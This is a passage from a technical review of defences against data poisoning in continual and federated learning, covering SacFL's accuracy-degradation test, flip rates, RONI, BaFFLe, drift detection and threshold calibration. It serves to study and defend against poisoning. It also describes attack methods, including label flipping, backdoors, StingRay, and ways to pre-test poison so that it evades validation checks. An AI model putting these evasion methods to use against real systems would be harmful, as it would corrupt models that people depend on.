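where $a$ and $b$ are the original and new accuracies and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. Complete forgetting then gives 100% whatever the number of classes. The correction makes sense only if the original accuracy was well above $c$.

### Counting newly wrong examples

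Accuracy can hold steady while the model gets a different set of examples wrong. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2026), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, studied this in software that scans phone apps. If an update lets through malware that the previous version caught, users have a problem even if the new version is better on average. They count negative flips, examples that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. The negative flip rate is

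$$\mathrm{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i \ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of test examples, $y_i$ is the correct label of $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Positive flips go the other way. The fall in accuracy from one version to the next is the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. In a toy case that they give, two updates both lower accuracy by 0.1, but one has a negative flip rate of 0.1 and the other has 0.3, which means that it also corrected 0.2 of the examples.

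Adding the negative flip rate to the test would be easy. For each proxy image, the server would store one bit recording whether the old encoder and decoder classified it correctly. Suppose an attacker wants the model to stop recognising biplanes. Among 100 proxy images of airplanes and automobiles, ten biplanes flip to "automobile", while the model now correctly classifies ten badly lit cars it used to get wrong. Accuracy is unchanged, so the degradation rate is zero, but the negative flip rate is 10%.

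Benign updates also cause flips, so this measure needs a threshold as well. Ghiani and colleagues trained detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, in three-month instalments. With plain sequential training, a small neural network newly missed 3.2% of the malware after an average update. It newly missed 1.2% even when trained on all the data so far. A linear classifier reached 6.4% with one of the continual learning methods. In a harder version, with a hundred malware families arriving ten at a time, one replay method's negative flip rate peaked at 18.9%. These experiments had no attacker, so it remains open whether flips separate poison from ordinary forgetting any better than accuracy does.

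They also reduced the flips with a distillation penalty that gives extra weight to examples the old model got right. For one learner, newly missed malware fell from 3.4% to 1.2%, while the share of malware detected fell only from 83.9% to 83.1%. On a second dataset, the penalty lowered the same learner's detection rate by almost four percentage points.

### Where the proxy data come from

It is easy to find more photographs of airplanes for CIFAR-10, but there may be no public equivalent for a factory's parts or a hospital's scans. Zhong and colleagues don't explain how they built the proxy pool for their own experiments.

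The server has to measure the original accuracy on the same proxy images it uses for the later test. Suppose a client's model scored 0.90 on the client's own photographs but would score only 0.60 on the proxy images, because they come from a different kind of camera. If the server recorded 0.90 as the original accuracy, it would compute a degradation of 33% before the client had trained on anything. Proxy images that are too easy cause a different problem, because they will hide damage. If they are all clean side views of airliners, accuracy on them may stay high after an attack that ruins the model on the blurry, half-hidden airplanes in the clients' photographs.

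A balanced test set doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. In an experiment in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018), ten honest clients each held images of a single handwritten digit, and five attackers labeled images of ones as sevens. The server scored each client's update by its effect on accuracy over 10,000 images of all ten digits. Nine of the ten honest clients got a negative score in every one of 3,000 iterations, just as the attackers did. A client that holds only threes pushes the model towards answering "three", which makes it worse at recognizing the other digits.

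In continual learning, the new data usually cover only the new task. The model in this experiment was a single layer shared by all the digits. With separate decoders, training on threes can't directly push down the outputs for other digits, so *SacFL* should do better. But training still changes the shared encoder, which could damage earlier tasks and make some honest clients look malicious.

Proxy data from public sources are also open to poisoning, since the attacker can publish images too. Wrong labels in the proxy set make real damage look smaller. For example, if a random fifth of the labels in a two-class proxy set are wrong and true accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the server measures a fall from 0.74 to 0.56, a degradation of 24% instead of 33%. An attacker who can guess which public images the server uses can also evade detection without tampering with them, by testing the poison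 on those images in advance and keeping only what doesn't visibly reduce accuracy on them. A defender can make this harder by keeping the choice of images secret and checking the labels by hand, which is feasible for a few hundred images.

### Reject on Negative Impact

The idea of judging new training data by the harm it does goes back to spam filters. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns from emails its users have received. In their dictionary attack, the attacker sends spam containing an entire dictionary. Training on this spam makes the filter treat every word as slightly more likely to indicate spam, so it starts to remove legitimate mail from the inbox. An attack using common words from internet newsgroups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker supplied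 1% of the training messages.

Their defence, Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 messages for training and 50 for validation from the existing mail, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new email, and compares their mistakes on the 50. The defender repeats this five times with fresh draws and averages the results. The small training set helps because a single email among thousands would have almost no measurable effect.

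Each dictionary attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the validation set. None of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two values caught every attack email and flagged nothing else, though the gap is not very large and Nelson and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

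RONI failed completely against the other attack, a focused attack, in which the attacker tries to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by sending spam containing the words it is likely to use. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the target emails. The target email hasn't arrived yet, so the validation set contains nothing like it. *SacFL* has the same weakness if the attacker's target is missing from the proxy data.

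RONI also tests examples one at a time, so it can miss examples that do harm only together. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018) present StingRay, an attack that exploits this. The attacker starts with examples that have the label the attacker wants for the target, and alters each one slightly to resemble the target. The attacker discards any example that would noticeably worsen the model by itself, and keeps adding others until the model misclassifies the target. Each example would pass RONI's test, which doesn't measure their combined effect. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) found a similar problem with filters that look for unusual examples. If an attacker places poisoned points close together, each can look normal.

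Suciu and colleagues also tried a version of RONI for a defender who already knows of one misclassified target. This version measures only each example's effect on that target. That makes a targeted attack easier to find, but the method still tests examples one at a time, and an attacker can spread the effect over many examples so that each has only a small one. Both versions are slow because the number of models to train grows with the number of examples.

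*SacFL* tests the effect of a client's whole dataset at once, so it will detect poisoned images that do harm only in combination, provided the harm reaches the proxy data within the first epoch. The server needs no extra training because the client has already done it, but the test doesn't identify which images are responsible. An attacker can also still divide the harm between clients or rounds. If several clients each shift the encoder slightly in the same direction, each may pass the test while the average moves a little further every round.

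### Rejecting updates by their validation error

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) adapts RONI to federated learning by testing clients' models instead of training examples. For each client, the server computes the combined model with and without that client's model and compares the two error rates on a small validation set. It then removes the $c$ clients whose inclusion raises the error rate most, where $c$ is the assumed maximum number of attackers. *FedGraM* (2025) describes the same procedure under the name RONI. A variant replaces the error rate with the loss, which also reflects how confident the model is in its predictions.

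In the experiment, 20 of 100 clients were malicious and sent parameters designed to defeat the server's way of combining models. The server used 100 validation images of handwritten digits. It combined the models in one of three ways. The trimmed mean drops the most extreme values of each parameter and averages the rest, and the median takes the middle value of each parameter. Krum, as described by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, keeps the single update that lies closest to its nearest neighbours. These are the resulting error rates on test images:

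| Way of combining | No attack | Attack | Attack, rejecting by error | Attack, rejecting by loss | Attack, rejecting by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

(The attackers designed the attack on the median for the trimmed mean.)

Rejecting by loss worked much better than rejecting by error for the trimmed mean and the median. A likely reason is that removing one client in a hundred changes the combined model so little that few of the 100 predictions change, while the loss still changes. With the median, rejecting by error was worse than doing nothing, because the server rejected honest clients. *SacFL* could measure loss on the proxy data as easily as accuracy, and loss would probably work better for a small proxy set.

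Krum's poor result looks like another case of joint harm. The malicious models are nearly identical, so if the server leaves one out, Krum can pick another, and no single attacker appears to have much impact. *SacFL* avoids this by testing each client's encoder alone.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* notes that validation-based rejection slows down learning from new data, since the server may misclassify a client with new data as an attacker. This drawback matters especially in continual learning. The method also requires clean data on the server, which most federated defences are designed to work without. Of the seventeen defences that Zhang and colleagues benchmark, only FLTrust assumes the server has any.

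*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses the clients' own labeled data, which is plentiful, to check each update. In each round, a random group of clients tests the new combined model on their private data. Each client compares the model's errors, class by class, with those of recently accepted models, and votes to reject the new one if the change is unusually large. The server discards the update if enough clients object. On CIFAR-10 and a set of handwritten characters, this detected backdoors with up to 100% accuracy and rejected fewer than 5% of clean updates. The voting clients had no examples of the backdoor, but they could detect it because training it into the model changed the errors on ordinary images of one or a few classes. An attacker who knew about the defence could tune the backdoor to leave the errors on its own data unchanged, but the other clients' data differed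 enough that they usually still detected it.

Malicious clients can vote too, either to let a poisoned model through or to block a clean one, so the scheme requires an honest majority. It protects privacy better than *SacFL* because the clients test only the combined model, so the server never needs to see an individual update, and secure aggregation still works. But the server can't tell who was responsible and has to throw away the whole round.

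To use this scheme for earlier tasks, clients would have to keep some of their old data, which *SacFL* tries to avoid. The comparison with recent models would also need to change. Andreina and colleagues expect a clean model to improve gradually from round to round, and they start the defence only once training has stabilised. But a benign new task would make errors on old classes jump in the first round after the change, and voters using a threshold learned from more stable rounds would probably reject the model.

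## Setting the threshold between poisoning and ordinary forgetting

A threshold on lost accuracy works only if poisoned tasks do clearly more damage than benign ones. Zhong and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. They split each dataset into five two-class tasks and poisoned the second, once by flipping labels and once with a backdoor. The third task was benign. These are the degradation rates at the start of each task:

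| Dataset | Attack | Poisoned second task | Benign third task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Label flipping | 65% | 39% |
| FashionMNIST | Label flipping | 45% | 11% |
| CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 61% | 22% |
| FashionMNIST | Backdoor | 70% | 33% |

All four poisoned tasks scored above 40% and all four benign ones below it, so they set the threshold at 40%.

### What eight measurements can support

The worst benign task is one point below the threshold and only six points below the mildest attack. Benign rates vary by much more than that, differing by 17 points between the two CIFAR-10 runs and by 22 between the two FashionMNIST runs.

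Zhong and colleagues also chose the threshold after seeing all eight numbers, so we can't use those numbers to estimate how often it would be wrong on new tasks. If a fifth benign task came from the same distribution as these four, it would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all of them, and a score much above 39% would be a false alarm. They then used the 40% threshold in runs with three larger tasks, where they say it detects attacks accurately, but they give no detection or false alarm rates.

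A more serious problem is that the poisoned task always came second and the benign one always third, so the comparison can't separate the effect of poison from that of position. The benign task started from an encoder that the poisoned task had already damaged. Since the test compares accuracy with its original level, part of the 39% may be left over from the attack. On the other hand, the server's averaging over time normally mixes the first task's encoder back in once the second task is under way. This should protect the first task when the third arrives, but it starts too late to protect it when the second arrives. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

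The backdoor results suggest that a task's position in the sequence matters. The persistent backdoors of Guo and colleagues usually lowered ordinary accuracy by only a few points, but here the backdoored task removed 61% and 70% of the accuracy on the first task. This backdoor may have been unusually crude, or a clean second task might have done most of the same damage, in which case the test is detecting the arrival of a second task rather than poisoning. One could find out by training two copies of the same model on the same second task, one with clean data and one with poisoned data, and comparing their degradation rates.

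### Why benign tasks cause different amounts of forgetting

Ordinary forgetting depends heavily on the network and the training method. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) split CIFAR-10 into two benign tasks of five classes and measured accuracy on the first task before and after training on the second. Accuracy fell from 93.3% to 66.9% with plain sequential training, a relative degradation of 28%, and from 72.3% to 46.1% with EWC, a relative degradation of 36%. With learning without forgetting, it fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%. A degradation threshold of 40% would therefore leave little margin above ordinary forgetting for EWC and far too much for learning without forgetting.

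Forgetting also depends on how similar the new task is to the old ones, but similarity can either reduce or increase it. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) found both effects in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*. In one experiment, a network learned to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs, and then learned either two more animals or two vehicles. It forgot less when the second task was also about animals. In the other, the network first learned four classes together (deer, dogs, ships and trucks) and then learned cats and horses. This time it forgot deer and dogs more than ships and trucks.

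Their explanation is that forgetting is worst at intermediate similarity, and that similarity depends on how the network represents the images. A network trained only on animals has not learned to represent vehicles differently, so its representations of all the tasks are fairly similar, and the less similar task causes more forgetting. A network trained on both represents them distinctly, so training on cats hardly affects its performance on trucks.

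A simplified model makes this more precise. Suppose the lower layers are frozen and a single layer between them and the separate heads continues to train. Ramasesh and colleagues show that a training step on the new task then changes the old head's output for an old image $x$ by

$$\Delta f_{\text{old}}(x) = -\eta \sum_{(x',y')} \Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L(f_{\text{new}}(x'),y')}{\partial f}\,h_{\text{new}}^{\top}h_{\text{old}},$$

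where $\eta$ is the learning rate, the sum runs over the new images $x'$ and their labels $y'$, and $h_{\text{new}}$ and $h_{\text{old}}$ are the weights of the two heads. $\Theta(x,x')$ is the overlap between the features of the two images, that is, the sum of the products of corresponding features. If the new images share no features with the old ones, the overlap is zero and the old predictions don't change. If the new task is the same as the old one, the overlap is large but the model already gives the right answers, so the derivative of the loss $L$ is small. The damage is greatest when the images share features but need different answers.

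This describes label flipping rather well, since flipped labels train the model to give wrong answers for images that may look much like old ones. But it also applies when an honest supplier sends wolf images to a model that has learned to recognize dogs.

When Ramasesh and colleagues blended images and labels from two tasks in varying proportions, forgetting peaked at intermediate proportions. More recent work doesn't settle how general this pattern is. In experiments in *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), forgetting of the first task rose steadily as a later task shared fewer classes with it, and also rose with the amount of data. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a 2021 paper on small theoretical networks that supports the peak, and a 2013 paper that found an inconsistent effect that depended on the network's activation function. A defender therefore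 can't reliably predict the damage from a benign task by looking at its images, and has to measure it on the model itself.

Benign damage can also be concentrated in one part of the old knowledge. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a network on six broad categories and then replaced the animals in two of them, for example foxes and porcupines with possums and raccoons. Of the four unchanged categories, the network forgot large carnivores most and the object categories less. A defender who checks each earlier task separately, to catch attacks like that of Han and colleagues, will sometimes find one task badly damaged by benign data, so the per-task threshold needs its own benign measurements.

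### Lost information and mismatched decoders

A saved decoder can fail even though the encoder has lost nothing. Suppose that training merely shuffled the order of the encoder's features, so that the feature in position 1 is now in position 7. Every old decoder would read the wrong features and accuracy would collapse, yet the encoder would still contain everything needed to recognise an airplane. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, use this example to argue that the usual measure exaggerates forgetting. They propose refitting the decoder before testing it. Representation forgetting is then

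$$\mathrm{Acc}(D^{*}_{\text{before}}\circ E_{\text{before}})-\mathrm{Acc}(D^{*}_{\text{after}}\circ E_{\text{after}}),$$

where both accuracies are for the old task, and $D^{*}$ is the best linear decoder for each encoder, trained on the old task's own data.

The difference is large. Every task in the table below is benign. The middle columns give accuracy on the first task before and after further training, with the degradation in brackets.

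| Experiment | Later tasks | Before | Old decoder | Refitted decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramasesh and colleagues, DenseNet | 1 | 86.9 | 47.5 (45%) | 80.2 (8%) |
| Ramasesh and colleagues, ResNet | 1 | 77.1 | 59.2 (23%) | 75.9 (2%) |
| Ramasesh and colleagues, VGG | 1 | 79.7 | 58.8 (26%) | 79.0 (1%) |
| Davari and colleagues, ResNet | 1 | 85.8 | 63.6 (26%) | 80.1 (7%) |
| Davari and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 9 | 82.2 | 20.8 (75%) | 64.8 (21%) |
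| The same, with learning without forgetting | 9 | 82.1 | 36.2 (56%) | 70.1 (15%) |
| The same, with replay of stored examples | 9 | 82.4 | 61.3 (26%) | 76.0 (8%) |

The rows with one later task use two five-class tasks from CIFAR-10, and the rest use ten tasks from CIFAR-100. Three of the seven benign runs exceed 40% with the old decoder, and none comes close to 40% with a refitted one. These networks had finished training on the later tasks, whereas *SacFL* runs its test after a single epoch, so the figures don't predict its false alarm rate. But they rule out 40% as a universal boundary between poisoning and forgetting.

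Filus and colleagues instead fitted a linear map from the new features back to the old ones and left the old decoder unchanged. This restored most of the lost accuracy. It restored essentially all of it with Learning without Forgetting, but not with the other methods, which suggests that some information had been lost or had become hard for a linear decoder to read. A simple nonlinear map did no better.

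Zhong and colleagues mention the same effect, attributing a slight decline in their method's accuracy over many tasks to small changes in the encoder that weaken its fit with older decoders. Their test for poison measures this loss of fit as well as any loss of information.

A defender could add a refitted decoder to the test with little extra computation. For each earlier task, the server would fit a new last layer on some of the proxy images, using the new encoder's features, and measure accuracy on the rest. Accuracy has to be measured on separate images because ResNet-18 has 512 features, so a linear decoder can fit a hundred images almost perfectly even if the features are useless. When examples are scarce, the server can use a simpler method, which is to average the features of each class and assign a new image to the class with the nearest average. Davari and colleagues did this with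 only five stored images per class, on a network trained with a loss that pulls images of the same class together. They got 48.0% accuracy on the first of ten tasks, compared with 20.8% for an ordinary network with its old decoder.

The refitted score also needs a baseline. When Ramasesh and colleagues fitted a linear model to the activations of an untrained network, it scored between 42% and 54% on five classes, where guessing would give 20%. A refitted decoder that scores 45% on such a task may be getting nothing from what the encoder once learned. (Their linear models drew on all the network's layers, which also makes recovery look somewhat easier than it would be from the last layer of features alone.)

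Neither group included an attacker, so the evidence doesn't show that benign tasks cause mismatches while poison destroys information. Poison could cause a severe mismatch while leaving the information intact, and users would still get wrong answers until someone replaced the decoders. The refitted score is probably more useful for deciding what to do after an alarm. If accuracy recovers, new decoders may be enough to restore the service.

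Ramasesh and colleagues also found that the network forgot less, and learned the new task just as well, if they trained only the new task's head for up to five epochs before letting the rest of the network change. A freshly initialised head seems to disrupt the encoder while it settles. The old decoder that stays attached during the first epoch in *SacFL* may also disrupt it. The client could instead go back to the encoder it received, train a new decoder on it, and only then train the encoder for the epoch that the server will test. This should make benign tasks look more benign, but the defender would have to check that it doesn't make poisoned tasks look more benign too.

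### A rotation that looks like a new task

Oda (2026), in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, gives another example of a decoder failing for a harmless reason. Some continual learning systems test whether two tasks are compatible by checking whether the decoder from one works on the other. Oda trained an encoder on upright handwritten digits, froze it, and compared upright digits with rotated ones, keeping the labels unchanged. The swap score, in which higher values mean greater incompatibility, rose from 0.02 without rotation to 0.15 at 30 degrees and 0.80 at 90 degrees. Reassigning the labels of most classes gave scores just as high.

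The encoder had never seen rotated digits, so it mapped them to regions of the feature space that the decoder had not been trained on. The effect was weaker in two large pre-trained image encoders, where rotating CIFAR-100 photographs raised the score from about zero to between 0.07 and 0.27.

*SacFL* differs in that its encoder keeps training and its old decoders receive images from their own tasks. Rotated images in a new task would never pass through an old decoder, and could affect the test only by changing the encoder. Oda's result therefore doesn't mean that a rotation would set off the alarm in *SacFL*. It does confirm that a decoder fails on unfamiliar features, whatever the cause, and in *SacFL* changes to the encoder can make the features of old images unfamiliar.

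Oda's alternative separates a change in the inputs from a change in how labels relate to them. It trains two small networks to predict which of two tasks an example came from. One receives only the features, and the other also receives the label. If the label improves the prediction, similar features must have different labels in the two tasks. With rotated digits, the resulting label score stayed within about 0.01 of zero while the input score rose from 0.25 to 0.84. When Oda reassigned labels instead, the label score rose with the number of classes affected.

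This comparison could help a defender whose supplier sends new photographs of classes the model already knows, since flipped labels would raise the label score. It needs labelled old examples, and an attacker could exploit the fact that it gives no weight to regions of the feature space where only one task has data. If an attacker rotates the images and also flips their labels, the new features may barely overlap with the old ones, and the label score would stay near zero. Oda's system treats pairs with so little overlap as incomparable, and a defender should do the same rather than take the low score as evidence that the new task is safe.

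### Valid and adversarial drift

People who work with data streams, such as network traffic or sensor readings, have faced a similar problem for longer. They call a change in the data over time concept drift, and their detectors raise an alarm when, for example, a classifier's recent error rate rises well above its earlier one. Many detectors set their threshold with a statistical bound on how far an average can stray by chance. Such a bound can rule out chance as the cause of a change, but it can't show whether the cause was an attack or something ordinary, such as a new season.

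Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, call the two cases adversarial and valid drift. They also distinguish attacks that corrupt scattered examples from attacks that inject a false concept, a cluster of examples that looks like a real new pattern. Both kinds of attack can slow a system's adaptation to a real change, and a false concept can also make the system adapt when nothing has changed.

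They tested five standard detectors on twelve data streams, each paired with the same kind of classifier. In one set of runs they flipped 5% to 25% of the labels, and in another they inserted between 10 and 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. Performance got steadily worse with more poison, and with enough false concepts the classifier did worse than random guessing under every one of the five. Their own detector, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data and gives less weight to examples that don't fit, held up much better. (Their summary score is confusing, because its formula measures lost accuracy but they treat higher values as better.)

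Korycki and Krawczyk's detector would need adapting before it could replace the test in *SacFL*. They assume that valid drift becomes more common as the stream goes on and that poisoned examples are usually a small part of the new data. When one supplier provides a whole task, every example in it may be poisoned, so the new data may contain only the false concept.

*Online AutoML* (2026) tested whether a standard drift detector's alarms coincide with poisoned examples in traffic from internet-connected devices. None did when the labels were flipped. With noise added to 40% of the examples, one alarm in 24 fell on a poisoned example for an ordinary model, and one in two for a model trained to resist attacks. This criterion is strict because a detector usually needs several errors before it raises an alarm. Even so, treating a drift alarm as a sign of poisoning would be a mistake.

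Many of these detectors have two levels, a warning and an alarm. At the warning level, the system sets recent data aside and trains a new classifier in the background, which replaces the old one only if the alarm follows. A server could treat a suspicious encoder similarly, keeping it out of the average while it runs more proxy images and trains for another epoch.

### Measuring benign tasks first

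A defender can set a better threshold by using benign tasks they trust. They copy the current model, train the copy on a trusted task for one epoch, compute the degradation rate, and discard the copy. One epoch is enough because the test itself runs after one epoch. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, a real task lasted up to 500 local epochs, so forty of these trial runs would add less than a tenth to the training for a task of that length.

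Each rehearsal starts from the same model and has the same earlier tasks as the real new task will, so differences in position in the task sequence don't affect the comparison. The network, learning rate and proxy images should also match. The trusted tasks should range from near copies of earlier tasks to unrelated ones, since intermediate cases may cause the most forgetting. They should also include harmless changes the defender expects, such as a different camera.

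The defender then decides what false alarm rate $\alpha$ to tolerate. With $n$ benign rates sorted from lowest to highest, the threshold is the one in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. If the real benign task resembles the rehearsed ones, the chance that it scores above this value is at most $\alpha$. For a 5% rate and forty rehearsals, $k$ is 39, so the threshold is the second-highest rate. At least 19 rehearsals are necessary for a 5% rate and 99 for a 1% rate. Four benign measurements, the number in the experiment of Zhong and colleagues, can support only a 20% rate.

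This calculation assumes that the rehearsals are independent draws, and they often won't be. Ten spare classes yield 45 different pairs, but each class appears in nine of them, so 45 rehearsals contain much less information than 45 independent ones would.

The tolerable false-alarm rate also depends on how many tests the server runs. If fifty clients start a new task together, a 5% rate produces an average of 2.5 false alarms per task. Limiting this to one false alarm in twenty tasks would require a rate of 0.1% per client, and therefore at least 999 rehearsals. When a client's deer/dog task is wrongly flagged as poisoned, *SacFL* restrains the client's training and doesn't store the task's decoder, so the server can't use it to check later encoders. If attacks are rare, most alarms may be false even at a low rate.

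Setting the threshold this way controls only false alarms. To estimate how many attacks it would miss, the defender should run trials with poisoned copies of the same tasks, including attacks weakened to avoid detection. If the forgetting rates for poisoned and clean tasks overlap heavily, no threshold will work well and the defender needs another signal.

### Allowing for a small proxy set

Even with a perfectly chosen threshold, a small proxy set makes the measured rate noisy. If a task's accuracy is $a$ before and $b$ after, each measured on $m$ images, the standard error of the degradation rate is roughly

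$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\frac{b}{a}\sqrt{\frac{1-a}{a\,m}+\frac{1-b}{b\,m}}.$$

The formula treats the two measurements as independent. But both use the same images, so their errors partly cancel and the true figure is usually somewhat lower.

Take a benign task that lowers accuracy on one earlier task from 0.90 to 0.60, a true degradation of 33%. With a threshold of 40%, noise alone will sometimes cause an alarm:

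| Proxy images | Standard error | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 21% |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 13% |
| 500 | 2.6 points | Under 1% |

Noise can also make the server miss attacks. With 100 images, the server would miss about one in five attacks with a true degradation of 45%, like the label flipping on FashionMNIST.

A true rate of 39% is much harder to separate from a threshold of 40%. Keeping the chance of a false alarm at 5% would take more than 9,000 proxy images for a single earlier task with an original accuracy of 0.90. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and a two-class task gets 2,000 of them.

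Averaging over several earlier tasks reduces the standard error if each task has its own images. With four such tasks and 100 images each, it falls by half, to about three points. Averaging over fifty clients helps much less when their decoders run on the same proxy images, because many decoders will tend to get the same unusually hard images wrong.

If the rehearsals use the same proxy images as the live test, the spread of their results already includes this noise and the threshold needs no extra margin. It does need one if it was set using a larger proxy set. Suppose a defender sets the threshold at 40% using thousands of images but will have only 100 for the live test. To keep false alarms at 5% for a benign task at the limit, they would have to raise the threshold to about 50%, and the 45% attack would then usually get through. Collecting more images is generally better than adding a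 margin.

### Recalibrating as tasks accumulate

A threshold that suits the third task may be wrong for the tenth. In *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026), forgetting grew with the number of tasks, and accuracy dropped by up to 20% over ten tasks. Task order also strongly affected final accuracy across four learning methods and data ranging from images to text. A defender who calibrates on one sequence of tasks therefore learns only which threshold suits that sequence.

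The simplest solution is to repeat the rehearsals from the current model before each new task, using the accuracy just before that task as the baseline. Refitting the old decoders occasionally would remove accumulated mismatch, but it changes the baseline, so the defender must then record the accuracies again.

Only results from trusted data should be added to the collection of benign results used to set the threshold. If every live task that passes the test were added, an attacker could submit a series of mildly poisoned tasks, each just under the threshold, and their high rates would gradually raise it. Since Hu and Duan proved that some poisoned tasks are indistinguishable from legitimate ones, it is also sensible to set a fixed ceiling based on how much accuracy users can tolerate losing. A task that exceeds the ceiling needs a response even if its data are entirely legitimate.

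## Detecting poisoning from the model's update, and rolling it back

The accuracy test in *SacFL* needs saved decoders, a record of past accuracies and clean examples of every earlier task. A defender who lacks any of these can instead examine the update, which is the change that training on the new task made to the model. Checking the update is useful even with good proxy data, because it can look unusual when accuracy on earlier tasks hasn't changed. However, an unusual update isn't necessarily harmful.

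### How far the activations move

Pawlak and colleagues built a detector that uses only the new task's data and two copies of the model, one from before training on the task and one from after. It compares their activations, the outputs of each layer. (The encoder's features are the activations of its last layer.) Once the model has finished training on the task, the defender takes these steps:

1. Run the new task's images through both copies and record the activations of every layer.
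2. Average the activations over all the images, which leaves one vector per layer for each copy.
3. For each layer $l$, compute the distance $v_l$ between the two vectors.
4. Add up the distances from the first layer onwards, which gives running totals $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_L$.
5. Plot the totals against the layer number, draw a straight line from the first point to the last, and measure its angle $\beta$ to the horizontal.

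If $\beta$ exceeds a threshold angle $\alpha$, the defender treats the task as poisoned. The running total rose for both clean and poisoned tasks, but faster for poisoned ones.

The angle is simpler than it looks. With the layers one unit apart on the plot,

$$\tan\beta=\frac{c_L-c_1}{L-1}=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=2}^{L}v_l ,$$

so it depends only on the average distance per layer, leaving out the first layer. A defender could skip the geometry and set a threshold on that average.

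To choose the threshold $\alpha$, the defender trains on one trusted early task several times with different random seeds, computes the angle each time, and sets $\alpha$ to the largest angle or the 90th percentile. In the experiments, the trusted task was the second task of CIFAR-100, because the first had fifty classes and all the others had ten. This calibration takes less work than rehearsing on many benign tasks, but it is weaker because repeated runs on one task show only how much the angle varies by chance, and benign tasks may differ from one another by much more.

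*SacFL* treats a large value of a very similar distance as a sign that the task has changed, whereas this method treats it as a sign of poisoning. Both interpretations can hold if poison moves the activations further than a benign change of task does. That seems plausible when every earlier photograph was sharp and the new ones are blurred, but less plausible when the next honest supplier has a different camera. The experiments don't cover that case, because all their clean tasks were ordinary CIFAR-100 photographs.

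Averaging over the images before taking the distance also loses information. If training moves the activations for deer in one direction and those for dogs equally far in the opposite direction, the average does not change.

### How many alarms are right

With the largest clean angle as the threshold, the detector caught 80% of the tasks in which Pawlak and colleagues corrupted every class. Its accuracy over clean and poisoned tasks together was 92.3%. When they corrupted only half the classes, it caught 60%, and its overall accuracy was 86.2%. They describe the test set as 92% clean and 8% poisoned, a split meant to reflect that attacks should be rare in practice.

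If all these figures shared that mix, the detector would be of little use. Among 1,000 tasks, 80 would be poisoned, and catching 80% of them would give 64 correct alarms and 16 misses. An accuracy of 92.3% means 77 errors, so the other 61 would be false alarms, and only 51% of alarms would be correct. The same calculation for half-corrupted tasks gives 106 false alarms, with 31% of alarms correct. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 92% accurate, about the same as the first result and well above the second.

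The appendix rules out this reading. At this threshold, 97.8% of clean tasks passed, and the reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones (31% poisoned). A detector that never raised an alarm would be only 69% accurate on that set. The paper's detector raised one false alarm in 45 clean tasks, so it would raise about 20 false alarms in a stream of 1,000 tasks with 80 poisoned.

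Pawlak and colleagues tried five ways to set a threshold from the calibration angles. The counts below match their percentages, and the last two columns convert these counts to a stream with 8% poisoned tasks. The interquartile range (IQR) is the spread of the middle half of the angles.

| Threshold | False alarms (of 45) | Caught, all classes corrupted (of 20) | Caught, half corrupted (of 20) | Alarms right, all corrupted | Alarms right, half corrupted |
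|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum + IQR | 0 | 16 | 4 | – | – |
| Maximum | 1 | 16 | 12 | 76% | 70% |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 17 | 14 | 77% | 73% |
| Maximum − IQR | 4 | 19 | 14 | 48% | 41% |
| 75th percentile | 9 | 19 | 16 | 29% | 26% |

The 90th percentile did at least as well as the maximum on every measure. Lowering the threshold further catches a few more attacks but soon makes most alarms false.

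All of this depends heavily on one false alarm in 45 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is under 0.1% to about 12%, and at 12% only 37% of the alarms for fully corrupted tasks would be right. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the 45 tasks reuse the same hundred classes.

The general rule, for a share $\pi$ of poisoned tasks, a detection rate $s$ and a false alarm rate $f$, is

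$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

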